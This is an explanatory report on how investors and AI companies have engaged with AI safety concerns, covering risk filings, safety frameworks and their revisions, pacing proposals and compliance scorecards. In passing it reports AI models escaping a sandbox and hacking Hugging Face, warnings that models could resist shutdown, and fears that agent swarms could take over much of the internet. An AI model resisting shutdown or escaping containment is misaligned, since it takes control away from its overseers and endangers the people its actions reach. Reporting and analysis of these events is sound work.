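# How investor and corporate engagement with AI safety concerns has changed over time

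## What counts as engagement with AI safety concerns, and how is it observed?

AI safety is the study and practice of preventing harm from artificial intelligence. Some of the field deals with everyday faults, such as biased or unreliable software, and some with the concern that very capable systems could escape human control or help someone kill on a mass scale. Since the early 2010s, the investors and companies that finance and build AI have at different times funded work on that second concern, ignored it, voiced it and fought it. These investors and companies include venture capitalists, stock-market investors, large technology companies such as Microsoft and Google, and newer companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

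Engagement with AI safety concerns is any observable response to them, friendly or hostile. Outsiders cannot see what a fund manager or chief executive believes, so they treat speeches, pledges, budgets, legal filings, votes, prices and donations as signals that engagement has changed.

### Two senses of "safety"

AI risk, broadly defined, is any harm or loss linked to AI, including lawsuits, competition, bias, fraud and job losses. AI safety concerns, narrowly defined, are worries that advanced AI could cause large-scale harm through loss of human control or catastrophic misuse.

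Microsoft used the broad sense in its 10-K for the year to June 2026 (the annual report US listed companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC). The company warns shareholders that its models may be flawed, its data may be biased, and its systems may produce offensive or illegal output. Much of the passage concerns harm to Microsoft itself through legal liability, regulation and brand damage.

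The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before its initial public offering, is an example of engagement in the narrow sense. Boston 25 News, in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, quoted its warning that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, quoted another warning, that models could "resist shutdown". The prospectus also covers the loss of big customers and local opposition to data centres, so one document can contain engagement in both senses, and counting its pages won't separate them.

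Whether engagement has risen depends on how broadly it is defined. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 10-Ks and found that the share of companies naming AI among their risk factors (the passages on what could hurt the company) rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. They then read 444 risk sentences from the 2024 filings of 50 companies, including the ten largest US technology firms. They found none about dangerous AI capabilities, and their breakdown has no entry for AI pursuing goals of its own. Engagement with these two topics was therefore flat at best, since a count that ends at zero cannot have risen. However, fifty companies is a small sample, and the law requires companies to disclose only risks that matter to their investors, so the zero doesn't prove indifference.

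*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covered more kinds of document and had similar results. It coded 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the top 100, 41 acknowledged that AI can discriminate, four acknowledged dangerous capabilities and two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals or values. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that build general-purpose AI themselves, 11 acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment. These low counts can't be compared with the earlier zero to show growth, because the two studies used different companies and documents. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no listed shares.

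Concern about catastrophic misuse is harder to count. The taxonomy behind both studies puts AI-written malware and AI-designed biological weapons into one category, which 35 of the top 100 companies acknowledged, so the figure doesn't show how many were concerned about each. Word counts also depend on which terms researchers choose. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI's public writing, "safe" and "safety" occur 687 times in 2024 and "ethics" seven times, so a researcher who searched only for "ethics" would find almost no engagement.

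Measuring change requires a boundary between catastrophic and lesser risks, because the counts on either side of it have moved so differently. The philosophy paper *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls the narrow definition of the field the "Catastrophic Conception" and argues against any sharp boundary between the two kinds of risk. That may well be right as advice on how to organise research.

### Who engages, and what they stand to gain or lose

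A venture capital fund collects money from pension funds, university endowments and other institutions and buys stakes in young private companies. When it sells a stake, it keeps part of the profit and the institutions get the rest. The sale usually comes when the company lists on a stock exchange or a larger firm buys it, so a safety argument costs these investors most when it delays the sale or reduces the proceeds. Such a delay seemed likely in September 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signalled that the company would not go ahead with its listing amid mounting safety risks, according to the L.A. Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

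Companies that emphasize safety can also do well financially. Researchers who had left OpenAI over safety founded Anthropic in 2021, and by September 2026 the company was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, compared with $965 billion in its previous private funding round. No one knows how much its reputation for caution contributed to that valuation. The L.A. Times credits the company's growth to its programming product, Claude Code.

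Stock-market investors, from index funds to individuals, earn money from dividends and rising share prices. They lose if safety measures hold back profits. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges it to weigh its mission against shareholders' interests, and Axios suggested in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that some investors might discount the stock for that reason. Investors also gain if caution prevents an accident that would have lowered the share price, but this matters less to those with diversified portfolios. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) sets out the standard theory that investors can diversify away a harm that hits one firm, so they need no extra return for bearing it. They can't diversify away a harm that hits every firm, although extinction is a special case because, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic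 Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

The remaining group is the companies themselves. Incumbent firms are large, established businesses that build, supply or sell AI, such as Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia. They make money from software, advertising, cloud computing and hardware. Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose models. Some are incumbents, while newer ones such as OpenAI and Anthropic rely on subscriptions, fees for using their models and money from investors.

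Much of that money flows on to the incumbents. *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times) reports that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and thezvi's account of the prospectus adds $111 billion for Google and $31 billion for Microsoft. If safety arguments slowed the training of new models, they would therefore threaten suppliers' sales too. Microsoft warns in its 10-K that governments may restrict the development or availability of advanced models on safety grounds.

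However, safety is also a selling point. Anthropic uses it to court business customers, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has accused AI laboratories of stressing security dangers because they plan to sell security products. The groups also overlap. Google and Amazon both sell computing power to Anthropic and receive non-voting shares in it, so neither speaks about AI safety purely as a supplier.

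### The signals

| Signal | Who sends it | What it costs the sender | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Executives, fund partners | Almost nothing | Whether the speaker would give anything up |
| Commitments | Mostly AI companies | Nothing on signing; embarrassment or worse if outsiders catch a breach | Whether the company would have done the same anyway |
| Spending on safety | Frontier AI companies, incumbents | Staff and computing power that could have gone into products | Whether the money reduced any danger; companies choose what to label as safety |
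| Investment in safety start-ups | Venture capital funds, some incumbents | The return on other deals; nothing if the start-up looked profitable anyway | Whether the investor fears a catastrophe or sees a market |
| Filings | Listed companies and those about to list | Little to add a warning; possibly a lawsuit for leaving one out | What managers believe or do |
| Votes on shareholder proposals | Stock-market investors, chiefly large fund managers | Very little; perhaps a cooler welcome from management | Why the investor voted that way |
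| Share prices | All buyers and sellers together | Real money for those who trade on a wrong view | Which piece of news moved the price, or what traders think of harm to outsiders |
| Political spending | Companies, founders, investors | The sum given, often small beside the donor's wealth | Which of the donor's interests the money serves |

Shareholder proposals are requests that investors put to a vote at a company's annual meeting, and they rarely bind the company. The text of a company's filings is better evidence of what its lawyers think it prudent to disclose than of what its engineers worry about. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, a false or incomplete 10-K can bring SEC enforcement, private lawsuits or even criminal charges. That discourages lying, but it also gives lawyers a reason to list every risk they can think of, in boilerplate that could appear unchanged in almost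 any company's report. Fear of liability may also keep managers from admitting a specific fault.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

The cost column matters because, as the economist Michael Spence argued in 1973, a signal is informative only if senders who lack the quality it advertises would find it too expensive to copy. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of environmental ratings, applies this argument to corporate promises. Any firm can publish a net-zero pledge, so the pledge is "cheap talk", the economists' term for communication that is free to the sender. Decommissioning a coal boiler is a more informative signal because it is expensive.

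Suppose two AI companies are each about to release a model. The worried one believes that another month of testing would save it $150 million in expected harm. The indifferent one puts that saving at $10 million. Either would gain $40 million in goodwill from looking careful, and a month's delay would cost either one $100 million in lost profit. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Worried company | Indifferent company |
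|---|---|---|
| Makes a free pledge to be careful | +$40 million | +$40 million |
| Delays the release by a month | 150 + 40 − 100 = +$90 million | 10 + 40 − 100 = −$50 million |

Both companies make the pledge, so an observer can't use it to tell which one is worried. Only the worried company delays. The delay is a costly signal because it would be expensive for a company that did not hold the view it expresses.

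This result depends on the figures chosen. If the goodwill were worth $120 million, the indifferent company would come out $30 million ahead by delaying, and an observer could no longer use the delay to tell the two companies apart. The same would happen if the model wasn't ready and the month would have cost only $20 million. The size of a sacrifice therefore proves little unless an observer also knows what the company got in return and what it would have done anyway, and outsiders seldom know either.

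Costs also fall at different times. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four kinds of costly signal in AI:

- tying hands, a public commitment that hurts the sender only if it backs down;
- sunk costs, which the sender accepts from the start, such as large investments in testing facilities;
- installment costs, which fall due later, such as continued verification of AI systems;
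- reducible costs, which the sender pays up front and can later earn back, such as investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

Much corporate safety spending probably belongs in the last category, since a more dependable model is also easier to sell. A large safety budget is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a company takes safety concerns seriously.

Real cases are harder to classify than the example. The Indian Express reported that in 2026 OpenAI paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks after its AI agents had behaved in unintended ways. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes Anthropic's decision in April of that year not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its skill at cyberattacks. Both decisions seem to fit the second row of the table, but outsiders don't know how much profit either company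 gave up, and Anthropic did give selected technology partners access to the model. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) proposes looking beyond promises to the "natural" signals that organisations produce in the ordinary course of business. Companies have less reason to stage these signals because they don't think of them as messages.

### Attention and agreement

An investor who spends heavily to defeat an AI safety law is engaging with safety concerns, and may take them more seriously as a political force than someone who signs a supportive letter and then forgets about it. Whether an actor responds to a concern at all (attention) and whether the response supports it (agreement) therefore need separate measures.

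The replies to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's September 2026 call for slower AI development show why. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, told the companies to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, likened them to a cartel. A tally of prominent people discussing AI safety that week would count all four as engaged. A tally of agreement would separate Altman and Hassabis from Sacks and Gomez, and it would be hard to place Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who backed independent auditors but in the same post wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster.

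Silence is hard to interpret under both measures. A company that doesn't mention loss of control over AI in its annual report has shown little public attention to it, but the omission isn't evidence that the company disagrees with the concern.

### Four periods

Changes in engagement are easier to follow when divided into periods. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) found breaks in British annual reports that match the first three below, but there is no reason to expect that venture capitalists or political donors changed on the same dates.

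- Before 2023: breakthroughs in deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, open the period around 2012.
- 2023: in March more than a thousand people, Elon Musk among them, sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, as Contrary Research records.
- 2024 to 2025: listed companies publish their first full round of annual reports since the release of ChatGPT.
- 2026: in April Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from the public.

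## What have large AI companies promised on safety, and when did the promises grow or shrink?

The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, reportedly made an ethics board a condition of its sale to Google in January 2014. Google published neither the board's membership nor its terms, so outsiders can't tell what Google had committed to do. Most later promises have been published, and their wording has changed considerably.

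### Statements of principle, 2016 to 2018

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit for research and good practice. Members promised to make AI "robust, reliable, trustworthy" and to oppose uses that would violate human rights. They set no tests or deadlines for these promises, and it is hard to see how anyone could have shown that a member had broken them.

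Google made a firmer promise in June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms, and a journalist could check that list against its contracts. But the list dealt with what people might do with AI. On loss of control, Google promised only in general terms to avoid "unintended results that create risks of harm".

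The only early promise specifically about advanced AI came from OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building AI better than humans at most paid work. It suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, and it reserved the right to decide which projects qualified.

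### Conditional promises, 2023 and 2024

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Company heads have seldom endorsed AI safety concerns in the narrow sense so plainly, but the statement contained no commitments.

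In July 2023, the White House obtained more concrete promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to have people inside and outside the company test new models for biological and cyber dangers before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. Most of this applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared practice. The forum required its members to cooperate but not to hold back any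 model.

Anthropic (2026) describes the core of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, as "if-then" commitments. The company would test each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If the model passed a set threshold, Anthropic had to apply a stricter package of safeguards against misuse and theft, which it called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards weren't ready, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026). It defined the lower levels in detail but left the higher ones, where a pause would be most likely, largely undefined.

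OpenAI published a similar Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic says its own example led them to do so. The timing is consistent with that claim, but the British government had also been pressing the companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies turned the idea into a common promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a framework before the following summit in Paris, to define when a severe risk would become intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep risks below that point. This is the strongest wording that a group of AI companies this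 large has accepted. However, each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. By the Paris summit in February 2025, more than sixteen companies had committed to such plans, according to Anthropic's *Paris AI Summit*.

Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, called the commitments a kind of "minimum viable product". They were often vague and thinly justified, and companies labelled them as preliminary, but Karnofsky thought that releasing them early and improving them would work better than waiting for mature research. On this view, critics should ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions. That seems right but incomplete, because a company can also weaken its promises when it revises them.

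### Revisions, 2025 to early 2026

Large AI companies have both expanded and cut back their safety promises. Anthropic made the largest changes to its text, as a comparison of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows, but Google and OpenAI had changed their promises earlier.

| Text | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
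| Google's AI principles | 2018: no weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people | February 2025: "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023: release only models that score "medium" or below once safeguards are in place | April 2025: release highly capable models if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk; OpenAI "may adjust" requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
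| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024: hold back a model, or add other protections, if it nears a danger threshold before safeguards are ready | February 2025: adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether other companies adopt similar ones |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | May 2025: a commitment "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | July 2026: recommendations for the whole industry, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |

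Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out weapons contracts, but under the 2025 version such a contract may be acceptable if the company supervises it properly. In the same month that Google revised the principles, Google DeepMind added an approach to deceptive AI to its safety framework, and that September it extended the framework to cover models that might resist shutdown. In 2025, then, Google loosened its promise on military use while extending its promises on loss of control.

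OpenAI's revision is also mixed. The old scores already took safeguards into account, so the new release rule isn't obviously weaker. But the company dropped mass persuasion from the dangers it tracked, and the clause about rivals did loosen its commitments. OpenAI said that if it used that clause, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall danger.

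Meanwhile, some promises gained legal force. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign, and the code gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. Companies that accept its safety chapter agree to assess severe risks, including loss of control, and to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral signed. xAI accepted only the safety chapter and rejected the ones on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures it said went beyond the Act. It had signed the Seoul commitments a year earlier, so it was apparently more willing to make promises that no regulator would review.

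California followed in September 2025 with SB 53, a law that requires large frontier AI companies to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and fines them if they don't follow it. Amodei had argued for a federal rule of this kind that June. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025), he warned that companies' incentives to disclose their safety practices might change as models grew more powerful.

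### Anthropic gives up its conditional pause

Eight months later, Anthropic changed its own policy. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the old version, Anthropic promised to stop if safeguards lagged. It now treats that level of caution as something the industry should reach together.

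Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on every developer. If the careful ones stopped while the careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic also said that thresholds had been much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't establish that the risk was high. By the time slower laboratory trials finished, stronger models were available. Some safeguards at the upper levels might also be impossible for any single company to achieve. Anthropic cited a judgment by RAND, a research institute, that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

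Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, expected complaints and defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) on the day it was released. Karnofsky wrote that the policy had always allowed revision if other developers made no similar commitments, but that it had been easy to get the impression that the company had given up the option of changing course. Critics argue that other people had relied on the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), written on 1 April, thezvi credited Anthropic with announcing the change in advance but argued that it had broken its word, and that companies and governments would now find it harder to trust one another's commitments.

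Both accounts are probably correct. The text contained the escape clause, but also a May 2025 summary that described the policy as "a public commitment". The timing weakens Anthropic's case, because the company dropped the promise in response to a situation it expected but that had not yet arisen. Anthropic acknowledges in the new policy that no developer had yet paused while others raced ahead without strong safeguards.

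In exchange, Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a roadmap of safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". One goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal system at least as good as all the participants in its public bug bounty at finding ways around its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records its completion in October. The deadline and measurable result made this goal more precise than most of the old policy, but the only consequence of missing it would have been embarrassment. The company also says it will match the stricter industry standard if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

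### From the July letter to the September call

By mid-2026 Anthropic was asking governments to impose rules that it would no longer follow on its own. In June it proposed mandatory outside testing and a federal agency that could block dangerous models. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026), the rules would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

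Then, in July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A week later, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026), the signers wanted the ability to slow development but took no position on when to use it, which helps explain how so many people could sign. CNN's report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), went further than the letter by presenting it as a call to slow down.

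The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence lab. Their employers were more guarded. CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Anthropic welcomed the letter. Google told Bloomberg that it was "committed to developing AI safely and securely" (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, 2026). Meta declined to comment to CNN.

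On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over much of the internet. Amodei argued that pausing had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but that researchers could now use the extra time to study it.

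Under the plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access. The other two steps depended on competitors and governments, and Amodei named no target speed.

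The Indian Express collected the responses of other executives, who turn out to have agreed to rather different things.

| Executive | What the executive endorsed | What the company undertook |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Pacing, and evaluators with employee-like access | To admit such evaluators too |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction of the essay, with details to work out | Nothing new; Hassabis pointed to an existing proposal for an industry standards body |
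| Elon Musk, xAI | Amodei's position as a whole: "Dario is right" | Nothing |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Independent auditors and mechanisms to make pacing "more than just talk" | A code of conduct for Microsoft's own models |

Altman's promise was the only one that matched Anthropic's. He defined the goal modestly, writing in a post quoted by Asianet Newsable, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'." He expected progress to remain rapid, but slower than it otherwise might have been because safety work is expensive. Nadella insisted that a handful of companies must not control the technology.

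### The White House accord and the November outline

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the work.

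The accord is notable mostly because Meta and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed it. Meta had refused the European code, and Huang had spent the month attacking the laboratories' talk of danger. But the accord's terms were easier to accept. Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026) notes that it names no common auditor or single testing method. It also sets no threshold at which a company must stop, whereas the Seoul commitments did, at least on paper. Amodei also signed the accord and called it "a start".

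On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out what a stronger regime might contain. The essay is an outline for legislation with five elements, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe:

- risk assessments that cover training and internal use as well as public release;
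- compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with power to block unsafe models;
- evaluators embedded in the companies;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successors;
- pacing, meaning that the government could stop training or deployment if a model's abilities passed set limits without matching progress on safeguards.

Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and wanted companies to remain liable for harm even when they had followed the rules. Amodei thought a general pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable".

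The pacing element closely resembles the promise Anthropic had withdrawn nine months earlier. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind, and in 2026 its chief executive called for the government to have the power to stop any company in that position. This fits the reasoning in the February policy, because a law that binds every company removes the fear that only the careful ones will stop.

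In the meantime, Anthropic took partial steps on its own. It planned to try waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, at most a quarter of the period Amodei proposed for the law. It postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

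Criticism came from people who wanted more. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for an outright ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), supported most of the outline but thought that a determined company could probably game a risk report without much difficulty, and that evaluators were already getting less than the "employee-like" access Anthropic and OpenAI had promised.

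### The case against pacing

Executives who sell chips and security software had other objections. Huang opposed the slowdown on grounds of national competition. When Trump told an industry conference by telephone in September that a slowdown would play into China's hands, Huang replied, "You're right. We're not going to let that happen, sir," according to Asianet Newsable (2026). At the signing of the accord, Huang argued that safety and innovation don't conflict, because safety is how companies earn trust. This argument against slowing down leaves open how large the danger is.

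Hock Tan, who runs the chipmaker Broadcom, is often grouped with Huang as a sceptic, but on weaker evidence. Asked whether the debate had changed Broadcom's long-term outlook for AI chips, Tan said, "No, not in the least." This was a forecast of demand, which someone who feared AI could also have made. George Kurtz of the security company CrowdStrike argued more substantively that slowing the most advanced models comes too late to prevent the problem, because models capable of dangerous behaviour are already in circulation, some free to download.

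Amodei responded on China by proposing to pair pacing with tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, so that the United States could be careful without losing its lead. This reply is coherent, but it depends on the controls working. The September essay indirectly answers Kurtz's objection, since the harm Amodei most feared would come from agents more capable than the present ones.

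Other critics focused on who would profit. Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, called the proposal self-serving. He argued that competition was "coming up fast", so a slowdown would protect the companies already in front, and that talk of dangerous AI was useful "hype & puffery" before a share offering. Nikesh Arora of the security company Palo Alto Networks called pacing "a ninja move", part safety effort and part commercial strategy, and warned that it could lead to fragmented regulation and higher compliance costs. Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block supported independent evaluation but opposed limits that leading laboratories negotiate among themselves, writing that "preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective."

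David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, told Anthropic and OpenAI, "You guys are the frontier." He said that if their unreleased models were really dangerous, they should slow down themselves and stop asking for regulation in return.

The replies partly answer these charges. The July signers had already described each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which is why they wanted tools that would apply to everyone. Amodei added that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Altman disagreed and said that OpenAI needn't wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to begin. Amodei also accepted that companies should act before any law passed, and wrote that they "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards", as The Indian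 Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) reports. The delays Anthropic announced in November are a small example of what Sacks had demanded.

Anthropic's June proposal is only partly open to the charge of protecting incumbents, because its thresholds would exempt most start-ups. They wouldn't exempt a well-funded challenger that was about to catch up, which is the competitor Burry had in mind. Dorsey's objection also still applies, since a limit on the rate of progress tends to preserve the companies' ranking at the time it takes effect. This doesn't prove that the laboratories were insincere, because a rule can improve safety and also benefit the companies that propose it.

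### More promises, with less in them?

The number of safety promises has grown. Six companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. By mid-2024, sixteen had signed the White House commitments and sixteen, many of them the same, had signed commitments at the Seoul summit. Since then, companies have added European commitments, risk reports, roadmaps, embedded evaluators and the September accord. Even the companies most hostile to regulation have signed at least one commitment.

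The promises also became more specific, but unevenly. One threshold in Anthropic's current policy, more exact than anything written in 2018, is met if AI could replace the company's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI's contribution doubles the rate of progress. But the policy has become vaguer about what should happen when a model crosses that threshold. The old version aimed to attach a defined set of safeguards to each level, whereas the new one recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the danger is under control. Anthropic admits that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

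AI companies' promises to stop were strongest between September 2023 and early 2025. They then weakened at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which made parts of their frameworks depend on rivals' behaviour, and at Anthropic in February 2026. Over roughly the same period, California and the European Union legally required companies to write a safety framework, publish some account of it and follow it. Unlike any earlier promise, this duty is enforceable, but companies largely decide what their frameworks contain. Anthropic now keeps a separate document to comply with such laws, alongside a more ambitious policy that it can rewrite at will and did rewrite four times between April and July 2026.

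## Have the companies kept their safety promises and paid for them?

A company that later weakens a promise may still have kept it while it was in force. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, made the most direct attempt to check whether companies kept their promises. They broke the eight commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of the researchers scored every company on every question, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024, and gave a zero wherever they found no evidence.

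OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). The average was 53%, and Apple, the last company to sign, scored lowest at 13%. These figures are less exact than they look, because the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 judgments and settled them in discussion with their co-authors. Some companies also earned points automatically. Those that don't make AI-generated sound or images passed on watermarking them, which partly explains the 92% average for that measure.

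The scores were much lower on the questions closest to catastrophic misuse. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested their models for every type of danger the commitments listed. On protecting model weights from theft, eleven of the sixteen companies got zero. (The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure.) But these zeros are weak evidence of broken promises, because companies have good reason not to describe their defences in public and some of the eleven hardly develop models at all.

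The study covers a single date, so it can't show whether compliance was rising or falling. It also can't show that the promises changed what the companies did, since OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without them.

### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, has graded AI companies repeatedly. A panel of outside academics and governance experts reads evidence on each company and gives the company letter grades in six areas, from testing for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute converts the grades to numbers (an A is 4.0, an F is 0) and averages them.

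The table combines scores from four Future of Life Institute scorecards: the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the July 2025 scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) and the *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
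| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| Average of the first six rows | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| Number of indicators | 42 | 34 | 35 | 37 |

The rise in scores from 2024 to 2025 is hard to interpret because the institute cut the number of indicators from 42 to 34 between the first two editions, then changed the mix again in December 2025. OpenAI's gain of 0.78 points in seven months is large enough that some of it probably reflects better conduct, but nobody can tell how much came from the changes to the indicators.

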